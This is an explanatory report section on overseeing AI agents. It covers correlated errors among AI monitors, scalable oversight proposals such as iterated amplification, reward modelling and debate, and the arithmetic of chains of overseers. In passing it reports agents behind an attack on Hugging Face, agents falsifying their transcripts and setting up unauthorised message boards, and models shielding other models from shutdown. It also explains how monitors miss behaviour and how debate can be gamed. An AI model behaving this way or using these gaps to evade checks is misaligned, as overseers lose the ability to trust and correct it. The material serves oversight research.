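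### Making overseers more independent

Using an overseer from a different developer may do little to reduce the errors it shares with the agent. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false statements, and counted how often both accepted a false one. They used 15 models from five families, which are series of related models, usually from one developer. In their main comparison, they used a probe to read each model's verdict from its internals. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

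The benefit was small partly because the overlap also depends on each model's accuracy. The table applies their formula to a hypothetical company that is choosing a second overseer when its first misses 20% of misbehaviour.

| Second overseer | Its miss rate | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
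| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |

Here, switching to a different family helps about as much as cutting the second overseer's miss rate by five percentage points. If the only available model from another family is five points less accurate, most of the benefit disappears. The benefit of adding more overseers is similarly limited. Kohli (2026), cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

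These averages may understate the benefit of using another developer's model as the overseer when the fault comes from one company's training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. Another company's model would not have had that training. But METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards, so the tendency isn't unique to OpenAI.

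Using another developer's model also means sending it the transcripts, which may contain customers' data or trade secrets. OpenAI limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could publish, and it would probably be even more reluctant to send 1,300 full transcripts to a competitor. An ordinary business has less to fear from using two AI suppliers, but it would still have to pay both and trust both with its data.

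A developer could train a separate model as an overseer, using different data or methods, which would keep the transcripts in-house. This would be expensive, and it is unclear which differences matter. Goel and colleagues found early signs that giving models different internal designs may not be enough to make their errors less alike. A specially trained overseer might also be less capable than the developer's best model, in which case the trade-off in the table would apply. This approach makes most sense when the developer knows which part of the agents' training caused a fault and can leave it out of the overseer's.

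Giving an overseer different evidence may help more than using a different model. Even very different overseers can't find what a transcript leaves out if that transcript is all they read. During the second visit to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To see how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and had an analysis agent look for the agent that wrote each one. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and a new search matched 99 of 100 messages to a likely author.

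The same unreliable model did the tracing, but a person could easily check its answers because a message either appears in a transcript or doesn't. The investigators also estimated when the agents had taken each action and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, which showed that the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Checks like these are valuable because they don't depend on the overseer's judgement, and records that worker agents can't alter are especially useful when some agents have falsified their transcripts. The main drawbacks are that these checks require access to the data and take time. OpenAI had earlier said that reconstructing the full data would take substantial extra time, and the investigators needed a third visit to use the data.

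Reading a model's internals with probes is another way to get different evidence, but that evidence may be less independent than it seems. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false statements, while both written verdicts in a pair accepted 13.3%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts. These figures don't show how well a probe and a written verdict would work together.

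Human spot checks add a reviewer whose faults are probably quite different from a model's. They work best if people choose some of the material at random, because people who read only what an AI overseer has selected may catch its exaggerations but won't see what it left out. Reading 20 full transcripts of a million tokens each would take about 1,000 hours at the speed assumed earlier, and METR found that short excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

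People can check whether two overseers share blind spots with much less effort by using runs they already know are bad. If the first overseer misses 10% of misbehaviour, a company needs about 200 such runs to get 20 that it missed, which the company can then give to the second overseer. The second should miss about two of them if it also has a 10% miss rate and its errors are independent of the first's, but about 12 if it misses 60% of what the first missed. Even a test this small would easily distinguish the two cases. However, the known runs may not resemble the misbehaviour that matters most, particularly if nobody has seen it yet.

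Where no known cases exist, a company can look for contradictions in its overseers' verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two overseers both accept both statements, the company can tell that they share an error without knowing the right answer. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of written verdicts shared, depending on the test. It can't expose overseers that are consistently wrong in the same way, such as two monitors that both wrongly accept "the agent had permission" and reject "the agent did not have permission."

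Outside investigators provide a different kind of independence, because they are less likely to share a company's assumptions or its interest in a favourable result. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But if outsiders use the company's own model to read the evidence, as METR and Redwood did, their analysis isn't independent of the company. In a similar investigation, they could have people and a second developer's model reread a random sample of the transcripts. This would take far less work than repeating the whole analysis and would give some idea of how much the company's model had missed.

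## Proposals for ending the regress of overseers

Suppose the software firm's coding agent has an overseer, and every overseer needs an overseer of its own. The resulting chain can continue forever, return to a system already in it, or stop at an overseer that nobody oversees.

No firm has infinitely many systems, so a chain of overseers must either circle back on itself or stop. A circle satisfies the rule that every overseer needs an overseer, but each system in it indirectly helps to oversee itself. Anyone who proposes a stopping point has to explain why the last overseer can be an exception to the rule.

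### Guards who watch one another

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), took up Juvenal's question. He contrasted it with a passage in Plato's *Republic* where Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought guardians do need oversight, but he observed that societies enforce many rules reasonably well even though "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

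One of his explanations arranges the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This works as long as watching a guard makes him honest, which is a strong assumption because a guard may fail to notice a theft, or notice it and keep quiet.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) objects that guards in a circle can easily collude, since each has indirect power over his own guard. If guard 2 threatens to report guard 1, guard 1 can put pressure on guard 3, who watches guard 2, so all three may prefer to say nothing.

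An endless chain of new monitors wouldn't solve the problem of overseeing the overseers. In Strulovici's model, each monitor can pay to investigate the previous one, and earns a reward for exposing wrongdoing but can instead accept a bribe to hide it. The reward must be at least as large as the guilty monitor's fine, or the two will agree on a bribe. But a large reward also tempts monitors to invent accusations, so the fine for a false accusation must be larger still, because the next monitor won't always catch it.

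If the next monitor catches 80% of invented accusations, the fine has to be at least 1.25 times the reward, and the next monitor's reward has to match that fine. Rewards therefore grow by at least 25% with each link, reaching about 87 times the original after 20 links. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, nobody in the chain investigates honestly. The failure spreads backwards through the chain because a monitor has no reason to investigate honestly if the next monitor won't.

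The proof assumes monitors who care only about money, which doesn't describe AI overseers. In the Berkeley experiments, models protected other models from shutdown without any payment. Copies of one model might also share blind spots, which would make a circle of them a poor safeguard.

Developers have some advantages over people who employ guards. They can stop overseers from communicating, replace them without notice, and test them as often as they like. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when nobody else can see what he observed. A developer could aim for something similar by planting misbehaviour and scoring overseers on whether they find it. Strulovici warns that Rahman's contract fails if the employer colludes with the worker. Likewise, planted tests mean little if the developer mainly wants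 its agents to look safe.

### Where the series can stop

In Hurwicz's other explanations, the series of guards comes to an end. Some rules need no guard. For example, a device in a car park can slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. A sandbox protects a firm in a similar way. Hurwicz also believed that some people, whom he called "intervenors", are honest enough to go unguarded and have the power to discourage corruption in others.

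The series of overseers can even end with people who are merely self-interested. Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their subordinates, which gives officials a reason to supervise them properly. Hurwicz also describes senior judicial officials who set up a sting operation against bribe-takers, probably because it helped their careers. He doesn't claim such incentives always work, and mentions that Prohibition was never effectively enforced.

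An off switch for AI agents helps only if people know when to use it, just as voters can punish corruption only if they find out about it. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to overcome this limitation by helping weaker judges, usually people assisted by AI, supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Three influential proposals from 2018 use human judgement mainly to train AI systems to behave well later without a person checking each answer. If the training worked perfectly, developers would have much less need for live monitors, but none of the proposals guarantees that it will.

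### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a way to train a model on questions that a person couldn't answer well alone. They give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system:

1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost, whom it would serve and what could go wrong.
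2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that final answer directly.
5. Copies of the improved model help the person with the next round.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person relies on her own knowledge. Once the model has learned to answer the questions she can answer alone, she can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and it then learns to answer those too. If she splits every question into five and the process reaches six levels, the model is imitating the result of answering 15,625 small questions.

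The person prevents the regress by deciding how to split each question and combine the answers. She applies her values in these decisions, for example in how much extra cost she would accept for a more reliable service, so developers don't have to define a good transit system in advance.

The proposal depends on the assumption that tasks can be broken into parts, so that a person with several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies need only do 10% better than one to give the model something to learn. They also point out that organisations regularly solve problems that no individual could.

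But it is unclear how many oversight tasks can be broken down well into smaller questions. In the fruit-fly experiment, asking which flies the agent had measured would have revealed the error, but someone had to think of that question. Other judgements, such as whether a few hundred commands made sense as a whole, may be hard to reach from answers about the parts.

The 2018 experiments used five computational puzzles, such as working out where an item ends up after 32 identical shuffles. This can be split into finding where the item goes after 16 shuffles, then where it goes from there after another 16. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as when it was trained on correct answers, but a hand-written program did the splitting. The experiments therefore show that the training can work when good decompositions are available. They don't show whether people can produce such decompositions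 for real problems.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard, in which the person also uses the model's help to inspect that same model as it changes during training. This oversight is circular because the model helps examine itself, but it still involves a person.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) begins with a person who gives feedback on an agent's work. A separate reward model learns from this feedback what the person wants, then scores the agent's attempts while the agent learns by trial and error. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad.

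When work is too difficult for a person to evaluate, she first trains helpers on easier tasks. Suppose she wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others assess the characters and the prose. She can train each helper by the same method, because a summary is easier to evaluate than a novel. The novel-writing agent could later help her evaluate something harder.

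The series of helpers ends because each has a simpler and narrower job than the system it helps to evaluate. Eventually the job is simple enough for the person to evaluate alone. This assumes that checking work is easier than doing it, which is clearly true of some mathematical problems. It can take an extremely long time to find a round trip that visits every point on a network exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.

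Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. A bare yes-or-no answer may be as hard to check as to produce, although an explanation usually makes checking easier. Another exception matters more for overseeing agents. Checking that the coding agent's fix makes invoices show the right date is easy, but checking that it broke nothing else is much harder. An overseer often has to do the second kind of checking, which may be harder than writing the fix.

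The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the agent writing it might learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose what to evaluate and another look for omissions, but this again relies on AI to notice what the person missed.

The proposal resembles a proof by induction if mistakes stay small. The person can trust the first helper because she evaluated it directly, and each trustworthy helper lets her train another. But induction needs every step to hold, and a helper will be only mostly reliable. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate over successive steps. The person also does a smaller share of the evaluation each time, so she becomes less likely to notice if errors are accumulating.

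### Debate

A person who can't judge an AI's answer might ask a second AI to point out flaws in it. But she may not be able to judge those criticisms either, since they can also be flawed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turn this regress into a game in which two AI debaters take turns making short statements and a person decides which one gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

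The debate can be short because it follows only one line of disagreement. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes, and the same method works for adding up a company's payments. Suppose the company made 1,048,576 payments. One debater, Alice, says they total £52,000,100, and the other, Bob, says £52,000,000.

Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong subtotal, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single payment.

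| Rounds completed | Payments still in dispute | Alice's figure | Bob's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | £52,000,100 | £52,000,000 |
| 1 | 524,288 | £25,700,100 | £25,700,000 |
| 2 | 262,144 | £13,100,100 | £13,100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | £51,300 | £51,200 |
| 19 | 2 | £190 | £90 |
| 20 | 1 | £140 | £40 |

The judge looks up that payment and finds it was £40. She has checked 20 simple additions and one line of the accounts. Checking the whole list at five seconds a line would have taken her more than 1,400 hours. If Alice had been honest, the records would have supported her whichever line Bob disputed.

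This procedure requires records that neither debater can alter, and Bob must be able to work out which half is wrong. More generally, debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so that honest argument wins. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a very wide range of questions, including some that would take too long for anyone to calculate in full. They present this as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real people and models.

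"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea with a very simple experiment. An AI judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

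Debate also has a weakness that Hurwicz identified in games generally. A result about the best strategy within the rules doesn't show that players will follow them. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable debater might tamper with the software so that both sides win, which would remove Bob's reason to expose Alice. Problems can arise even within the rules. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters may still disclose information they shouldn't.

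### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests in which people debated questions, many of them about physics, in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters were evasive or used ambiguous words, and the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

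RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits, illustrates the problem. Quick tests show that it has factors, but finding them is extremely difficult. Suppose Alice falsely claims that it has none. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to find a factor to know which. If he guesses, she divides the range he picked, and the process repeats. The judge will probably end up checking a range that contains no factor and conclude that Alice was right.

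A correct argument can look almost the same. It may also have many steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them must be wrong without being able to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought that much confidence was probably unreasonable.

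They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to stay correct despite a few. They thought many important decisions need arguments that are neither, and that iterated amplification might have the same limitation. The objection is serious because it applies even when the judge makes no mistakes and the honest debater is as capable as the dishonest one.

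One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules of this kind under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in steps that people can check. For a large change to a program, the coding agent would have to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works.

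### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is large.

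Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can reject her conclusion without finding the flaw by saying that exactly one part is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she divides the false claim again in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

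Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with an argument that is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be no more than

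*ρ* × *ε*,

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. This argument has a *ρ* of 4, so if each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. An argument with 30 steps that all have to be right has a *ρ* of 30. If each step has even a 3% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 90% chance of being wrong.

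The new rules therefore reject some correct arguments along with the obfuscated ones. This is a reasonable choice for safety, but it makes debate less useful. A coding agent could still win by supplying many tests that each give some evidence its program works. It would have more difficulty defending a correct program if the only justification were a long chain of delicate reasoning.

The method may also be hard to use in training. The proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With a *ρ* of 4 and a depth of 10, this is about one four-millionth of the largest reward available in the final round. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough for such a small reward to matter, and the computation the proof allows him grows more than eightfold with each extra part into which Alice may divide a claim. An earlier version of the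 main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the revised paper is dated July 2026.

### The person at the end

In all three 2018 proposals, the chain of overseers ends with a person, but she would do little of the judging herself. Training can require millions of examples, so a model usually has to take her place. In iterated amplification, a model learns to predict how she would split questions and combine answers. In recursive reward modelling, the reward model predicts her evaluations. Irving and colleagues expect a similar model to judge most debates.

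Developers can check a stand-in by comparing its judgments with the person's on the same cases. But a stand-in that agrees with her on those cases may still be wrong about others, and training can lead an agent towards the cases the stand-in gets wrong. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment with Atari games in which the reward model no longer received human feedback. A new agent learned to earn increasing scores from the reward model while its actual game score collapsed. The person therefore has to keep giving feedback throughout training.

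The human judge may also be unreliable. The proofs about debate assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly, but Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI's answers when they know it is usually right. The title refers to people's tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs.

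In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could then question a language model and change their answers. The model's answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting all the model's answers would have given them 75%.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a very short debate. The arguments helped when the model's own answer was wrong but gave no clear advantage overall. Participants who read them scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 69%. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

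In the second study, participants researched a model's long answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. The pairs probably did better partly because the people knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

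These studies used old models and people without specialist knowledge, who spent about seven minutes on each question in the first study. They didn't test a full debate, and trained judges with more time might do better. But the results show that putting a person at the end of the series isn't enough. Developers also need to check that this person judges better than someone who accepts whatever the AI says. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises the same concern about debate itself.

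Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in experiments on debate, but in most of these the judge was also a language model. This avoids human biases but leaves another AI as the final overseer. Other researchers hope that strong models can learn good behaviour from weaker supervisors, or that AI can help find better alignment methods. Researchers working on AI control instead plan for AI workers and overseers that may not be trustworthy, and ration scarce human attention.

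## How reliable a chain of overseers can be

In iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, people oversee one system, which helps them oversee a more capable one, and so on. Even if people oversee the first system perfectly, a later step can fail. The reliability of the last system therefore depends on the number of steps and how often each one succeeds.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to calculate how reliable a chain of overseers can be. They noted that regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation for an American nuclear reactor, while claims about chains of overseers had mostly been qualitative.

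Such a chain is called nested scalable oversight. Suppose the software firm trusts an old model and wants to use a much stronger new one. The old model could oversee the new one directly, or it could oversee a model of intermediate ability. If that went well, the firm would trust the intermediate model to oversee the new one.

### Elo ratings

The calculation uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Each AI gets one rating for its skill as an overseer and another for its skill at escaping oversight. If the overseer's rating is *E*_G and the overseen system's rating is *E*_H, the chance that the overseer succeeds is

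*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

An overseer rated equal to the agent it oversees succeeds half the time. One rated 200 points lower succeeds 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower succeeds 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one task, and general ability has a separate scale. Engels and colleagues assume that a model below some level of general ability can't do the task at all. Above that level, they assume skill rises in a straight line until more ability stops helping, as it does in noughts and crosses once both players know the best moves. The slope can differ between overseeing and escaping.

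The chain succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 81% of the time.

### When an extra step helps

Suppose the new model is 400 points above the old one in general ability, and that skill at overseeing and skill at escaping both rise by one point for each point of ability. Let *g* be this gap, *n* the number of equal steps, and *a* the overseer's advantage in rating over an opponent of the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

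(1 / (1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400)))^*n*.

The table compares a task where overseers have no advantage with one where they have an advantage of 400 points.

| Steps | Each step, no advantage | Whole chain, no advantage | Each step, 400-point advantage | Whole chain, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |
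| 10 | 44% | 0.03% | 89% | 31% |

Adding steps to the chain makes each step safer, because every overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level, but it also adds places where the chain can fail. However small the steps are, an overseer can't do better than it would against an opponent of equal ability. If it has no other advantage, it wins only half the time, so a chain of several steps would be unreliable. A 400-point advantage raises that to 91%, which is high enough to make a second step worthwhile but not a third.

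Intermediate steps therefore help only if overseeing is easier than escaping. For a gap of 400 points, a second step improves the odds only if the overseer's advantage is more than about 174 points. For gaps below about 240 points, a second step never improves the odds, however large the advantage. The best number of steps grows with the gap. Engels and colleagues find that nine steps are best for a gap of 1,500 points if overseers have a very large advantage.

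Even with the best number of steps, a chain of overseers may not be reliable enough. To have a 99% chance of success across a 400-point gap, the firm would need two steps and an advantage of about 1,120 points, which means overseers that beat equally capable opponents 99.8% of the time. A developer also faces the risk again whenever it has to build a new chain. If each chain has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed falls below half by the seventh.

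### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues estimated real slopes by having 14 language models play four games against one another, as overseers and as opponents. They then calculated how well the best chain would do at a gap of 400 points.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
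| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, overseers much more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Overseers improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It is far higher than the figures for the other games, but a random player almost never wins those. The trend is more encouraging, since judges improved with ability on three of the four sets of questions while debaters stayed about the same.

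In Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, yet the chain had the lowest success rate, 9.4%. A single step can't do better than that, because a chain can always be just one step long. Since opponents hardly improved with ability, the overseer at the start of the chain must be far behind even an opponent of its own level. Later overseers would do better, but the chain succeeds only if the first one does.

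Backdoor Code has the most worrying slope, but part of it arises because weaker models often failed to write a program that worked apart from the hidden flaw, which they had to do to win. Among programs that met this requirement, flaws hidden by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. The opponents' advantage from greater ability might therefore level off once all the models can program competently.

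### Weaknesses in the estimates

The weakest model in the experiment had 1,103 points for general ability and the strongest had 1,377, a difference of 274, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the lines beyond the data. Developers are most interested in chains that reach much more capable systems, and estimates for those would have to extend the lines even further.

The points came from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 411*, summarised evidence that a few favoured companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month. Even a fairly obtained overall score may be a poor guide to a particular skill. In *SocialGym* (2026), ten models played several kinds of game, and on one kind a small Gemma model came second while a larger one from the same series came last.

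*The Oversight Gap* (2026) casts doubt on whether more capable models are better overseers. Nine models acting as monitors scored 30 to 49 percentage points below the best possible result, and the shortfall had no detectable link to capability. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest link. But a 20-line program achieved the best possible result, and the models did almost perfectly once the researchers told them what to compare. For a task like this, a firm would gain more from better instructions than from adding another overseer.

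The models in these games were also role-playing. They tried to deceive because researchers told them to, and a model with its own reasons may behave differently. Results can also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In a simplified version of Mafia, *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.5 between models' deception scores before and after changes to the prompt. According to *WOLF* (2025), several earlier studies of similar games found that models lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies. This is compatible with the Mafia result, because overseers can improve faster and still be bad at detecting lies.

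All the models date from early 2025 or before and are much weaker than today's agents, so assuming that the same lines still hold would be risky. In the UK AI Security Institute's more recent tests, some newer agents broke rules undetected more often than older ones, which is a reason to doubt that skill at escaping stays flat.

Follow-up work in 2026 has clarified single steps more than whole chains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a weak judge gives better grades for training a stronger model when it uses debate than when it judges the answer alone. There is also little practical experience to compare with the calculation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

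Another weakness is that the calculation relies on a single game. If the overseer wins, the system it oversaw becomes the next trusted overseer. But finding a flaw in one program doesn't make the model that wrote it trustworthy, and missing one doesn't necessarily mean oversight has failed. A developer would test a model many times before trusting it. If attempts are independent, an overseer that catches only 10% of them has a 65% chance of catching at least one in ten. The published percentages are therefore probably too pessimistic about models that misbehave often. They may be about right for a model that misbehaves only once, when it matters most.

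Clark suggests that limiting how fast the stronger system can act could also improve the odds. A weak overseer might keep up with a much more intelligent system if it could take 100 actions for every one that system takes. This seems plausible, but none of the four games tested it, and most businesses use agents because they are fast.

### Whether failures have to compound

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that steps fail independently. But overseers in a chain may share blind spots, particularly if each model helped to train the next. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) represents this as a "common shock", an event that exposes every checker to the same weakness.

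Shared weaknesses make a second monitor less useful when two monitors check the same agent, but they raise the calculated reliability of a chain, in which every step must succeed. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time if the steps fail independently. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time.

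One step can also affect the next in ways that make the chain less reliable. An overseer with a small fault might approve a successor with a slightly larger one, and that successor might approve something worse. Engels and colleagues leave such dependencies out of their calculation, though they acknowledge that these could make errors grow or shrink.

It also leaves out repairs. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026), which concerns agents doing long business tasks, starts from the same arithmetic. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time. The paper proposes checking each step and redoing it if it fails. Suppose a check catches 80% of failures and a second attempt works 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and all ten succeed 89% of the time.

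This large improvement comes from an imperfect check. But it is much harder to verify that an AI system is fit to oversee its successor than to verify the results of business tasks, which software or a person can often do.

Some researchers hope AI systems could make the repairs themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable successor. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves, so early faults would shrink with each generation. People could also do the tasks they didn't yet trust the AI with, at least until human work became too slow. The post's author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but less sure that developers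 can reach it.

In a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a defender of chains compared the process to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. For example, a varied group of AI systems might notice when one of them started to go wrong and correct it. A critic replied that this was like having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government. Another objected that combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole.

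The comparison with a bowl works only if the systems can detect when they have moved away from the centre. If they can, multiplying the probabilities underestimates how reliable a chain is. But if the checkers cannot tell a faulty system from a good one, the fault goes uncorrected and later generations may inherit it. The critics in the discussion thought this was more likely, because training a model against signs of bad intentions may only teach it to hide those intentions.

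### The Godzilla objection

John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) rejects chains of overseers along with most other plans that rely on one AI to restrain another. It compares them to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan, a joke borrowed from the computer scientist James Mickens. On this view, stronger overseers add to the problem because people may end up with two dangerous AIs to deal with.

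Researchers can try to prevent the failures they foresee in such a plan, such as the two systems cooperating. Wentworth thinks this misses the main difficulty, which is that something nobody foresaw will go wrong and there will be no way to recover. People use an AI overseer to catch problems they can't notice themselves, so they are unlikely to notice one that the overseer misses.

Several people replied that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts all the time. Computer memory corrects its own errors, data centres keep working as their disks fail, and a simple "watchdog" circuit restarts a processor that stops responding. Wentworth answered that error correction rests on a well-tested mathematical theory, and that nothing comparable exists for AI. Another commenter added that these methods work because hardware fails mostly at random. An AI trying to get round its safeguards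 would not fail at random, so protecting against it would be closer to computer security than to reliability engineering.

One commenter instead proposed a guardian that could only decide whether to shut the other system down. If it misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it, provided they don't become careless because they have it, though false alarms also cause damage. This guardian would work as a backup, which differs from a chain in an important way. Two overseers watching the same agent can catch each other's misses, but if the second depends on the first having done its job, a single failure is enough to break the chain.

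Others argued that people could benefit from competition between AI systems, as customers benefit when companies compete. Wentworth replied that once the AI systems were much more powerful than people, they would have little reason to care what people wanted.

The reply closest to nested oversight proposed starting with a Tokyo policeman instead of a monster. The policeman trains a slightly stronger one, who trains a stronger one still, and any of them can say that the next would be a Godzilla and that he doesn't know how to prevent it. Wentworth answered that a chain of a hundred creatures between the policeman and Godzilla would only guarantee that something went wrong.

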